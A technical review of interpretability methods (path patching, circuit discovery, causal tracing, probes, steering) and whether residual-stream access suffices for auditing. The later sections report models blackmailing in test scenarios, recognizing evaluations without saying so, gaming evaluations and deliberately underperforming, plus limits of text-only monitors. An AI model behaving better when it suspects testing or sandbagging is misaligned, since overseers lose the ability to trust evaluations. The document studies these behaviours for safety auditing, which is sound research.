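*Interpretability in the Wild* introduced path patching to find out how GPT-2 small completes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". For the new prompts, the researchers replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name was the obvious answer. To test whether a sender head affects a receiver head's query, they used four forward passes:

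- **Pass A:** Run the new prompt and save the sender's output.
- **Pass B:** Run the original prompt and save every head's output.
- **Pass C:** Run the original prompt again, giving the sender its output from pass A and every other head its output from pass B. Let the MLPs and normalizations recompute, and save the receiver's query.
- **Pass D:** Run the original prompt once more with the receiver's query from pass C. Let everything later respond, and measure the logits.

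The table shows which hook points each pass uses, with the short names from TransformerLens.

| Pass | What the tool reads | What it overwrites |
|---|---|---|
| A | Sender's output (`z` or `result`) | Nothing |
| B | Every head's output (`z` or `result`) | Nothing |
| C | Receiver's `q`, `k` or `v`, or the final residual stream | Every head's output |
| D | Logits | Receiver's `q`, `k` or `v`, or the final residual stream |

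Pass C holds the other heads fixed to block indirect paths through them. Suppose the sender is in layer 3 and the receiver in layer 9. Without the freeze, the sender's new output could change a head in layer 5, which could then change the receiver's query. The MLPs still recompute, so a signal that passes through an MLP on its way to the receiver counts as direct, and the test doesn't show whether MLPs took part.

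When the receiver is the final residual stream, pass D only turns the stream from pass C into logits. Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small this way takes 146 forward passes per pair of prompts. When the receiver is a query, each sender needs both a pass C and a pass D. The researchers averaged their results over more than 200 pairs.

### The indirect-object circuit

GPT-2 small preferred the correct name in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences, and the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's. The researchers worked backwards from the logits to find the heads responsible for this preference.

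The researchers first patched the paths from each head to the logits at the last token. Patching heads 9.6 (head 6 in layer 9), 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference. These heads attend strongly to the correct name and raise the logit of whichever name they attend to, so the researchers called them name movers. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised the logit difference. These heads lower the logit of the name they attend to, perhaps to make the model less confident when it might be wrong.

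To find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John", the researchers patched the paths from earlier heads to the name movers' queries. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 stood out. At the last token, they attend mainly to the second "John". When the researchers patched all four paths at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", so these heads normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name.

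Applying the same method to the values of those four heads revealed two more pairs of heads active at the second "John". One pair attends to the first "John", and the other is made up of induction heads, which attend to the token after the first "John". Patching the paths to the induction heads' keys then revealed heads 2.2 and 4.11, which attend to the previous token. The search therefore needed queries, values and keys at different stages.

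The researchers also replaced the outputs of the four heads that influence the name movers with those heads' outputs on sentences that altered only part of the information. The outputs carried both the repeated name and the position where it first appeared. Reversing the position information changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the wrong name received the higher logit. Randomizing the name information lowered the difference only to 2.45.

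### How complete is the circuit?

The final circuit has 26 heads. To test it, the researchers replaced the output of every other head with its average over the three-name sentences and left the MLPs intact. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

But the model also works without the circuit's most important heads. When the researchers removed all three name movers, the logit difference dropped by only 5% because other heads compensated. Even head 10.7, which normally reduces the logit difference, began to increase it. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. They suspect that the backups exist because the model was trained with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

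To check whether the circuit was still missing anything, they removed the same set of heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared the two. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads produced small differences. A greedy search, which chose heads one by one to maximize the difference, found sets that produced a difference of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. (The circuit also kept 87% of the model's performance, but the match is a coincidence.) The circuit therefore reproduces the model's normal behaviour but leaves out much of what the model can do when heads are removed.

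Closely matching the full model under normal conditions is weak evidence that a circuit is complete. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head version, but it was easier to show that it was incomplete. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, also note that the score compares averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. If the full model's logit difference is 4 on each of two sentences and the circuit's is 2 and 6, the averages match even though the circuit is wrong on both.

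A user with access only at layer boundaries, and no weights, could have taken very few of the steps in this study:

| Step | Access inside layers | What boundary access gives |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the logit difference | None | The same result |
| Trace paths from heads to the logits | Head outputs | Layer totals |
| Trace paths to queries, keys or values | Head outputs and the receiver's `q`, `k` or `v` | Effects of whole layers on whole layers |
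| See where the heads attend | Attention patterns | Nothing about single heads |
| Remove the name movers, or everything outside the circuit | Write access to head outputs | The effect of removing whole layer updates |
| Write sentences that mislead the model | None | The same result |

The layer totals would be hard to interpret because layer 10 contains both head 10.0, which supports the correct name, and head 10.7, which opposes it, so their effects partly cancel. The researchers used their knowledge of the circuit to write misleading sentences that repeat both names. They inserted a remark such as "Mary had a good day" between the sentence that introduces the two people and the one in which John hands something over. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. Anyone could run that test through a chat window, but they might not have thought to try it without knowing the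 circuit.

Grouping heads by layer can also hide why a model fails. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found a similar circuit in GPT-2 Medium, then studied questions about the colour of an object in a list. The circuits for the two tasks shared 25 of their 32 most important heads. On the colour questions, head 12.15 in layer 12 helps the name-mover heads find the right object. Head 12.3, in the same layer, would normally suppress wrong answers, but here it suppresses all the colours about equally and slightly harms the result. Adjusting only four heads raised accuracy from 49.6% to 93.7%. An intervention on the whole output of layer 12 would have changed the helpful head as well.

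### Separate routes into an induction head

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended path patching to test a claim about any set of paths. They send the original text along the paths that the claim counts as important and an unrelated text along all the others. If the claim is right, the model's loss on each token should stay the same. They score the claim by

proportion explained = 1 − (average change in loss) / (average change when no path through the induction heads counts as important)

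This score uses the absolute change on every token, so errors can't cancel as they can in the indirect-object study.

The researchers tested the standard account of induction heads on a model with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. Suppose a text contains "Nathan", split into the tokens "N" and "athan", and later "N" again. According to this account, the induction head's query needs only the current token, "N". Its key needs the output of an earlier head that records which token came before "athan", and its value needs only "athan" itself.

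| Input to the induction heads | Simple account | Explained | Refined account | Explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | The token itself | 64.1% | Adds that token's route through layer-0 heads | 86.2% |
| Query | The token itself | 48.7% | Adds that token's route through layer-0 heads | 72.6% |
| Key | The previous-token head | 53.3% | The preceding token, through any layer-0 head | 55.8% |
| All three | All of the above | 28.2% | All of the above | 48.6% |

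The refined account helps because many heads in layer 0 attend partly to their own position. Their output there is another version of the same token, and the induction heads seem to use it. The combined scores are lower than the separate ones because all three inputs lose information at once.

Keys improved very little, which suggested that the induction heads also use earlier tokens. Letting keys and queries draw on the last three tokens raised the combined score to 55.2%. The remaining errors often involved names that had appeared before but didn't follow the induction pattern. One of the two induction heads also seems to copy any earlier token that's likely to recur. Adding the paths needed for such copying raised the score to 73.5%.

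The experiment works by giving a head's query, key and value different versions of the same residual stream. Editing the stream at a layer boundary can't do this, because the whole layer receives the same vector at each position. Someone with access only to the residual stream could remove layer 0's contribution from the stream entering layer 1, but this would change the queries, keys and values of all eight heads together.

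### Patching from one layer to another

A researcher without the weights can still test whether layer i directly affects a later layer j if they can read and overwrite the residual stream at every layer boundary and see the logits.

Write u_i for layer i's update on the original prompt and u′_i for its update on the new one. The signal to send is the change in layer i's update:

D = u′_i − u_i

1. Run both prompts, save the boundary streams and subtract to get D.
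2. Run the original prompt and replace x_j with x_j + D. Subtract this altered input from the stream leaving layer j to get the layer's new update, u*_j.
3. Run the original prompt again and replace x_(j+1) with x_(j+1) + (u*_j − u_j). Let the later layers respond and measure the logits.

In step 2, layer j receives the stream it would have received if only layer i's output had changed. Step 3 keeps layer j's response but leaves out D, which would otherwise reach the later layers directly.

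For example, suppose the stream is one number wide and there is no normalization. Layer i adds 1 on the original prompt and 3 on the new one, so D is 2. Layer j adds the amount by which its input exceeds 3. Without D, it receives 4 and adds 1, so the stream leaves at 5. With D, it receives 6 and adds 3, so the stream leaves at 9. Layer j's update has grown by 2, so the correct value to pass on is 5 + 2 = 7. Passing on 9 would mix layer j's response with layer i's own change.

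Since 9 − 2 = 7, the researcher can combine steps 2 and 3 into one run:

**add D before layer j, then subtract D after it**

The stream leaving the layer is then x_j + u*_j, which is what step 3 produces. So an interface that can only add vectors is enough, as long as it accepts a different vector at each token position. vLLM-Lens, for example, offers the right kinds of operation. To test layer i's direct effect on the logits, the researcher adds D to the last stream and leaves it there.

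A useful check is to send layer j the changes from the embeddings and all earlier layers at once. The layer's input should then equal the stream from the new prompt, and its update should equal u′_j, apart from rounding. The method relies on an ordinary residual stream, so it doesn't directly apply to models that mix several streams or reweight earlier outputs.

Unlike the head-level method in *Interpretability in the Wild*, this test holds everything between the two layers fixed, including the MLPs. A signal that passes from layer 7 to layer 9 through layer 8's MLP therefore doesn't count as a direct effect. A researcher would have to test 7 → 8 and 8 → 9 separately.

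The choice of new prompt matters as much for whole layers as it does for heads, because the same layer could look important or unimportant depending on what the new prompt changes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues showed this for a head by giving GPT-2 small prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N is a number. When they fed head 5.6 a noisy version of the input, the probability that the model would continue with a number fell from 88.1% to 82.5%. When they fed it a prompt with a different number, the probability was 88.0%. The head may detect that a number is present regardless of which number it is.

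### Experiments with whole layers

The closest published experiments are in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025). Most of them used Llama 3.1 70B, accessed through nnsight's remote service, NDIF, and ten maths problems from the GSM8K dataset.

In one experiment, they skipped a layer by passing its input straight to the next layer, then measured how much each later layer's update changed relative to its original size:

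relative change = ‖new update − original update‖ / ‖original update‖

Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half of the model had little effect on the later layers' updates, although it changed the final prediction about as much as skipping an earlier one. When they skipped a late layer only for tokens before a randomly chosen point, the tokens after that point hardly changed. They conclude that the later layers mostly refine the current prediction and don't compute results for other layers to use. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applies the same tests to models of protein sequences.

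Skipping a layer doesn't isolate its direct effect on a later layer, because the change also passes through every layer in between. A further experiment therefore removed one layer's contribution from a single later layer's input, without passing the change on. For most pairs of layers, this had little effect on later tokens, but a few pairs stood out, some of them far apart in the model. The researchers suggest that these pairs contain mechanisms such as induction heads. Their measurements can't confirm this, and because they report the largest change over all tokens and prompts, one unusual token could make a pair stand out.

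The paper's text describes subtracting layer s's contribution, x_(s+1) − x_s, but the printed equation subtracts x_s, the entire stream entering the layer. The formula is therefore worth checking before repeating the experiment.

This local test corresponds to step 2 of the layer-to-layer method, with D equal to minus the layer's whole update. Without step 3, it shows layer j's response but not whether that response affects the answer, because a change can strongly affect one layer without affecting later ones.

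### What a layer-to-layer test combines

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes GPT-2 small as a graph with about 32,000 connections between components. Each layer has 13 senders (12 heads and an MLP) and 37 receivers (a query, key and value input for each head, and one input for the MLP). A test from one layer to another therefore covers 13 × 37 = 481 connections. Between whole layers, counting the embeddings and the logits as layers, GPT-2 small has only 91 connections.

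If one of the 481 connections raises the logit difference and another lowers it by the same amount, the test may show no effect. The test also can't distinguish a layer that mainly moves information between tokens from one whose MLP processes information already at the current token. The 144 connections from heads to the MLP in the same layer lie inside layers, so no boundary test covers them.

Editing the stream at only some positions recovers part of the missing detail. Suppose the researcher adds D to layer j's input only at earlier tokens, and the layer's update at the last token changes. Attention must have carried the change through keys or values, because positions exchange information only through attention. If the researcher instead adds D only at the last token, the change there could come through the query, the token's own key and value, or the MLP.

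In the indirect-object task, a user limited to layer boundaries could send the changes in layers 7 and 8 to layers 9 and 10, at the last token only. A large effect on the logits would be consistent with the real circuit, in which heads in layers 7 and 8 change the name movers' queries. But it would be equally consistent with an MLP in layer 9 responding directly, and it wouldn't identify any of the heads.

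A hook at the midpoint would separate attention from the MLP. If the researcher adds D before the layer and subtracts it at the midpoint, only the attention sublayer receives D, and the MLP responds only to the resulting change in the attention output. For GPT-2 small, midpoint hooks would raise the number of testable connections from 91 to 325. Separating heads, or a head's queries from its keys and values, still requires either hooks inside the attention sublayer or the weights needed to recompute it.

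### Automating the search

Conmy and colleagues automated path patching with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with every connection in the graph and works backwards from the output. For each connection, it substitutes the value from the new prompt and measures how much further the model's predictions move from the original ones. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the connection permanently.

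The researchers tested ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should continue with a number above 17. The algorithm kept 68 of the 32,000 connections. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and these connections covered all five types of component in the known circuit.

ACDC was less reliable at finding components that work against the correct answer. When it searched for connections that preserve the logit difference in the indirect-object task, it missed the negative name movers, because removing them doesn't reduce that difference. Path patching by hand has the same problem. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), a circuit from Gemma-2-2B did better than the full model, apparently because it left out heads that suppress the answer.

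A circuit found on one sentence may also fail on another. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) took a GPT-2 circuit found on one subject–verb agreement example and used it to patch another. The difference in probability between the two verb forms went from 0.12 in the full model to −0.22, so the patched model favored the other form. Layer-level circuits could have the same problem, so averaging over many prompt pairs can hide cases where a connection has the opposite effect.

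ACDC lets the researcher choose the size of the components, so it could run on the 91 connections between layers. Before each layer, the tool would add a correction for every connection already removed, and subtract it afterwards. The corrections depend on what earlier layers do in the current run, so either the interface would have to compute them as the model runs, or the researcher would have to work them out one layer at a time over several runs.

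### Replacing write access with gradients

Edge attribution patching estimates the effects of all connections together. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) multiply the change in a sender's output by the gradient of the metric at the receiver's input:

estimated effect = (sender's new output − original output) · gradient at the receiver's input

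This needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many connections there are. It also needs no write access, because it uses the gradient to estimate the effect of an overwrite. The estimates are rough. On a task of completing documentation for Python functions, they accounted for only 27% of the variation in the true effects and tended to be about twice as large. But finding a circuit requires only a good ranking, and on two of three tasks the method recovered known circuits better than ACDC. Syed and colleagues suggest using it to shorten the list of connections before running ACDC on those that remain.

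KL divergence from the original predictions doesn't work as the metric here, because it is at its minimum of zero on the original run, so its gradient there is also zero. The researchers used measures such as the logit difference instead.

If a residual-only interface returned gradients as well as activations, a user could apply the same method between whole layers. The gradient at x_j includes both the route through layer j and the route that bypasses it through the residual stream. The bypass has the same gradient as the stream leaving the layer, so subtracting removes it:

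**estimated effect of i → j = D · (gradient at x_j − gradient at x_(j+1))**

Two forward passes and one backward pass would then give estimates for all the connections between layers. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) uses gradients at each layer's input to estimate connections between whole layers in this general way. Mamba is an alternative to the transformer that doesn't use attention.

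Newer methods use more computation to get better estimates. EAP-IG takes gradients at several points between the two prompts' activations. Edge pruning gives each connection a weight between 0 and 1 and trains these weights to keep as few connections as possible. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, edge pruning found GPT-2 circuits with less than half the connections at the same accuracy and also worked on a 13-billion-parameter model. Edge pruning needs gradients and write access to every connection.

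### Searching fewer heads

To reduce the compute that path patching needs, Accelerated Path Patching (*APP*; Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) first removes heads that are unlikely to matter, then runs ordinary path patching on the rest. It uses two scores to choose which heads to remove. One multiplies the size of each weight by how much that weight's input differs between the original and new prompts, so heads that behave the same way on both prompts score close to zero. The other uses activations from the original prompts alone, because some heads are necessary even though they don't respond to the difference between prompts.

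Searching only the heads that either score selects reduced the search by 56% on average and computation time by 60% to 93%. But the accelerated method missed some heads. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, ordinary path patching found 21 heads that restored 97% of the logit difference, while the accelerated method found 19 that restored 82%. On the same task in GPT-2 Large, the accelerated method found fewer than half of the heads in the ordinary circuit. Andersen and colleagues tested models of up to 7 billion parameters and patched only attention heads, so their results don't show how well the method works for tasks that depend on MLPs.

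| Method | Reads | Overwrites | Also needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path patching between heads | Head outputs; queries, keys or values | The same values | – |
| ACDC | Outputs of all chosen components | Each connection separately | – |
| Edge attribution patching | Outputs of all chosen components | Nothing | Gradients |
| Edge pruning | Outputs of all chosen components | Each connection separately | Gradients |
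| Accelerated Path Patching | Per-head activations; queries, keys or values | As for path patching | Weights |
| Path patching between layers | Residual stream at boundaries | Residual stream at boundaries | – |

Such shortcuts are mostly unnecessary for path patching between whole layers. Even Llama 3.1 70B, with 80 layers, has only 3,321 connections between its embeddings, layers and logits. Once the researcher has saved the residual streams from both prompts, testing each connection takes one forward pass.

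## How much is lost in practice with the residual stream alone?

Researchers with only the residual stream can detect a great deal about what a model represents, and they can change its behaviour by adding vectors. They have much more trouble explaining how the model reached an answer. Component access can help with that, and it sometimes also improves detection.

### What researchers do with the stream

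A linear probe multiplies a residual-stream vector x by a learned direction w and compares w · x with a threshold. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained such probes on Llama 3.3 70B in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), using simple examples of honest and deceptive text. The AUROC on their test sets was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to give 1% false alarms on ordinary chat, the probe detected 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

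A steering vector is usually the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting sets of texts. Researchers add a multiple of it to the residual stream while the model runs. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* tested this on a model trained to write Python type hints (notes giving a variable's type) during evaluations but not in deployment. Adding a steering vector during an evaluation made the model act as if it were deployed. This is a fairly strong test because the researchers had built in the behaviour and knew what the model should do in each setting.

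Patching the stream at one layer and position at a time shows where the relevant information is at each depth. The benchmark discussed below tests this method and sparse autoencoders trained on the stream.

With an activation oracle, the researcher feeds the saved vectors to a second language model along with a question such as "Does this model think it is being tested?" According to a system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Anthropic used an oracle in a blackmail test of a Claude model. By the oracle's estimate, the Claude model very often recognized the test without mentioning it. This estimate is hard to check because the oracle's answer is also generated text and nobody has an independent record of what the Claude model recognized.

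### Evaluation awareness in GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better in the test than in real use. Developers usually look for signs of this recognition in the model's written reasoning, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open-weight models in scenarios that tempt them to misbehave and found that most almost never mentioned being tested.

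The institute, which also built vLLM-Lens, found signs of evaluation gaming in GLM-5 and evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.5, but not in smaller models. In a scenario where the model could blackmail someone, Kimi K2.5 mentioned in about 25% of runs that it might be in an evaluation. It blackmailed at similar rates whether or not it mentioned this. A monitor that reads only the text can't detect whether the model recognized the same possibility in the other runs.

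The institute's researchers then tried to suppress evaluation awareness in GLM-5. They copied Anthropic's method of building a steering vector from texts that describe an evaluation and texts that describe a real deployment, and added the vector at every layer. As controls, they built vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing, such as one about placing a book on the bottom shelf and one about placing it on the top shelf.

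The book vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as the evaluation vector did, according to Smith, in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary of the experiment. Steering towards "bottom shelf" usually led to blackmail, while steering towards "top shelf" led to none, and the model often wrote that it was in an evaluation.

In the passages that Ivanov quotes, by contrast, Anthropic's random control vectors had substantially smaller effects than the vector that suppressed evaluation awareness. Random vectors may be too weak a control, since most random directions probably have little effect on the model, while the difference between two real sentences lies along directions the model uses. Either way, the GLM-5 result makes it hard to conclude that a change in blackmail came from a change in evaluation awareness.

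Other steering experiments are difficult to interpret too. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* built a vector from 270 pairs of prompts that contrasted an automated grader with a human evaluator. Steering towards the automated grader made the model more misaligned in scenarios about murder and corporate espionage, but slightly less misaligned in one about blackmail. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* found that the range of workable steering strengths shrank as models got larger, which would make the method harder to use on future models.

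### Factual recall, traced at two levels

The best-known study to use both levels of access on the same task is *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wanted to know where GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, recalls facts. They used 1,000 statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, has three steps:

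1. Run the prompt normally and save the hidden states.
2. Run it again with noise added to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model becomes less likely to give the right answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one hidden state at one layer and position. Measure how much of the right answer's probability comes back.

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 points. Late layers at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, as expected, because the model makes its prediction there.

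Read and write access to the residual stream is enough for this experiment. The result shows that by layer 15, the stream at "Needle" contains much of what the model needs to answer "Seattle". But the vector there includes everything earlier layers wrote, so the experiment doesn't show which components added the information.

The researchers therefore repeated the tracing with MLP outputs and attention outputs separately, restoring about ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last token of the subject, the largest effect was 6.6 points for MLPs and 1.6 points for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. These results suggested that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject and that attention later moves the result to where it is used. The researchers then changed individual facts by editing a single MLP's weights.

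The second experiment needed only each layer's attention and MLP outputs, not those of individual heads or neurons, so a residual-only interface would have been enough if it also exposed the midpoint of each layer, between attention and the MLP.

Separating MLPs from attention was less useful for editing than it first seemed. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the strength of the tracing effect at a layer barely predicts how well editing that layer's MLP works. Causal tracing may still correctly show where the information is during a normal run, but the location with the strongest tracing effect isn't necessarily the best place to intervene.

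### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), covers four tasks on models that include GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B. One of its two tracks scores methods for finding circuits, and the other scores methods for finding a particular variable inside a hidden vector.

In the circuit track, the benchmark measures faithfulness for circuits containing 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections. The score is the area between the faithfulness curve and 1, so a perfect method would score 0. On the indirect-object task in Llama, circuits of individual connections chosen with a gradient-based method (EAP-IG) scored 0.01. Circuits of whole components chosen with a similar method scored 0.19, and random circuits scored 0.74. On easy science questions, the three scores were 0.11, 0.67 and 0.74, so choosing whole components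 was only slightly better than random.

Part of this gap comes from how the benchmark measures size. Including a component counts as including all its outgoing connections, even if only one of them matters. Mueller and colleagues therefore also trained a small model with a known circuit and checked how well each method found the circuit's connections. The connection-level method had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.62 for the component-level method and 0.44 for random scores. Whole layers would combine even more connections, but none of the benchmark's baseline methods used layers as units, so the loss from having only layer boundaries remains unmeasured.

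The variable track is more useful to researchers who work only with the residual stream. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one. If a researcher copies in the part of the stream that represents the carry from a run on 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

The difficulty is finding the right part of the stream. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a set of perpendicular directions by training on examples of successful swaps. The other methods learn which of the stream's coordinates, principal components or autoencoder features to swap. For Llama, the table gives the best layer's score, with the average over layers in brackets. The first two variables come from the easy science questions and the third from two-digit addition.

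| What the researcher swaps | Answer token | Position of the answer | Carried one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 99 (88) | 84 (74) | 65 (54) |
| Selected coordinates | 100 (85) | 82 (69) | 58 (47) |
| Selected principal components | 100 (84) | 83 (72) | 56 (37) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 94 (74) | 67 (55) | 55 (38) |

At the right layer, the residual stream alone is enough to control which answer the model gives. Researchers can also change the position the model has chosen, such as the third option, separately from the letter printed there. When the model adds numbers, the carry is much harder to find. Llama may not add by carrying a one, or it may represent the carry in a way these methods miss.

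Autoencoder features scored no better than the residual stream's ordinary coordinates, even though those axes are arbitrary. The features may still be easier for people to label, which the score doesn't measure.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entries to the benchmark improved substantially on these results in the variable track with methods that use nonlinear functions during training. Researchers with only residual-stream access may therefore have room to improve their methods before they need more access. But a more flexible method can also fit a variable that the model doesn't use, so its successes need stricter testing.

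The benchmark doesn't settle whether attention heads or the residual stream are the better place to look for variables, because no variable was tested in both. For the science questions and arithmetic, the baseline methods searched the residual stream. For the indirect-object task, they searched the attention heads already known from GPT-2 small's circuit. That task also uses a different score, based on errors in the logits.

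### Heads and MLPs compared with the stream

Adding head outputs can hide a signal from a probe. Suppose head 1 writes +1 along some direction when a prompt contains an attack and −1 when it doesn't. Head 2 writes +2 or −2 along the same direction, at random. Their sum in the stream is 3 or −1 for an attack and 1 or −3 for a harmless prompt. A threshold on head 1's output is always right, while the best threshold on the stream is right only 75% of the time.

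Real streams have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so two heads rarely write along exactly the same direction, and a probe on the stream can often separate their contributions. Conversely, if many heads each contribute a small part of a signal, a probe on one head will miss most of it, while the stream contains the total.

Kawasaki and Lee's work on prompt injection is the clearest test of this on real models. An attention classifier performed better on unfamiliar attacks than a hidden-state classifier, which is evidence that component access can help with monitoring. But the attention classifier received information from every layer and the hidden-state classifier only from the last, so part of the advantage may have come from using more layers.

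Researchers who steer with fixed vectors lose less by using only the residual stream, because head access mainly helps them find a better vector to add. Rescaling a head's output is different, because the change depends on what the head computed for each token.

Zhang and colleagues note that researchers can train autoencoders on nearly any internal value, including attention outputs and neuron activations. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a word with a synonym, GPT-2's transcoder features were far more stable than its autoencoder features. In Gemma 2 2B, the autoencoder features were more stable, with an average overlap of 0.78, compared with 0.57 for transcoders. In Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B, the averages differed by only 0.02.

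The choice therefore depends more on the model than on the level of access. Ladner and Althoff also found that transcoders generally reproduced their training targets less accurately than autoencoders did. They attribute this to the difficulty of the task, since imitating the MLP's computation is harder than reconstructing an input, which is all an autoencoder has to do.

### Does an auditor need to see components?

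One position is that monitoring and auditing mostly depend on knowing what information a model has. If a probe can detect that a model is lying, an auditor may not care which heads produced the signal. The other position is that auditors also make claims about causes, such as "the model behaved well because it recognized the test", which need evidence about the components involved. The disagreement resembles a broader one in the field between what Barez and colleagues call "pragmatic" interpretability, which aims at useful safety interventions, and "ambitious" interpretability, which aims at a complete account of the mechanism.

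Findings from large models strongly support the first position. The institute's researchers found evaluation gaming in GLM-5 but not in smaller models. Researchers can therefore use a residual-only tool on a 745-billion-parameter model to study behaviour that full access to GPT-2 small would never reveal. The deception probes and the benchmark's answer-token results also show that the stream often contains a clear signal.

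A probe can flag the right model without giving auditors a reliable verdict. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers from December 2025, describes an exercise in which auditors had to find models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Without permission to train the models, the auditors classified only one of five correctly and flagged all three harmless models as suspicious. Deception probes correctly flagged a model called Cedar, which the auditors had missed, but the probes also reacted to unrelated behaviour, and the auditors couldn't trust their scores.

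Head or neuron access might have reduced these false alarms, but the exercise doesn't test that. Fine-tuning, which requires a different kind of access, worked best. A single example of the task was enough to bring out the hidden ability in every underperforming model. But fine-tuning sometimes improved harmless models too, in one case by 10 percentage points on a test of graduate-level science questions.

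The case for component-level access is stronger when the claim is about mechanism. Causal tracing needed separate MLP and attention outputs to suggest where facts come from, and no measurement at layer boundaries could have identified the name-mover heads in GPT-2 small. But component access doesn't guarantee an explanation, since redundant heads can hide one another's effects and some behaviours, such as one form of sycophancy in *Gotta Catch them all*, have no dedicated attention head.

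Many audits fall between these two kinds of claim. An auditor wants to know whether a model acts on the information it has, which takes more than showing that the information is present but less than finding a full circuit. In their history of probing, Barez and colleagues warn about moving from presence to use. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers catalogued much of the information they could extract from models' activations, and Barez and colleagues stress the need to consider what such findings justify. Interventions on the stream can help, but the book vector in GLM-5 changed the same behaviour as the evaluation vector, and steering alone couldn't explain why.

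With component access, researchers could next check whether the evaluation vector and the book vector changed blackmail through the same heads and neurons. If they did, the evaluation vector's effect probably had little to do with evaluations in particular. If they worked through different ones, the original interpretation would look more plausible. The GLM-5 experiments steered the model at every layer at once, so they can't distinguish between these possibilities.

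A fair comparison for monitoring would train the same kind of probe on the residual stream, the head outputs and the neuron activations, using the same examples and layers, and then test all three on unfamiliar kinds of deception. Kawasaki and Lee's study comes closest, but it covers prompt injection and compares attention from every layer with one vector from the last layer. The deception probes in Llama 3.3 and the oracle that Anthropic used on Claude have no counterparts that read heads or neurons, so we can't tell from their results how much an auditor misses by reading only the residual stream.
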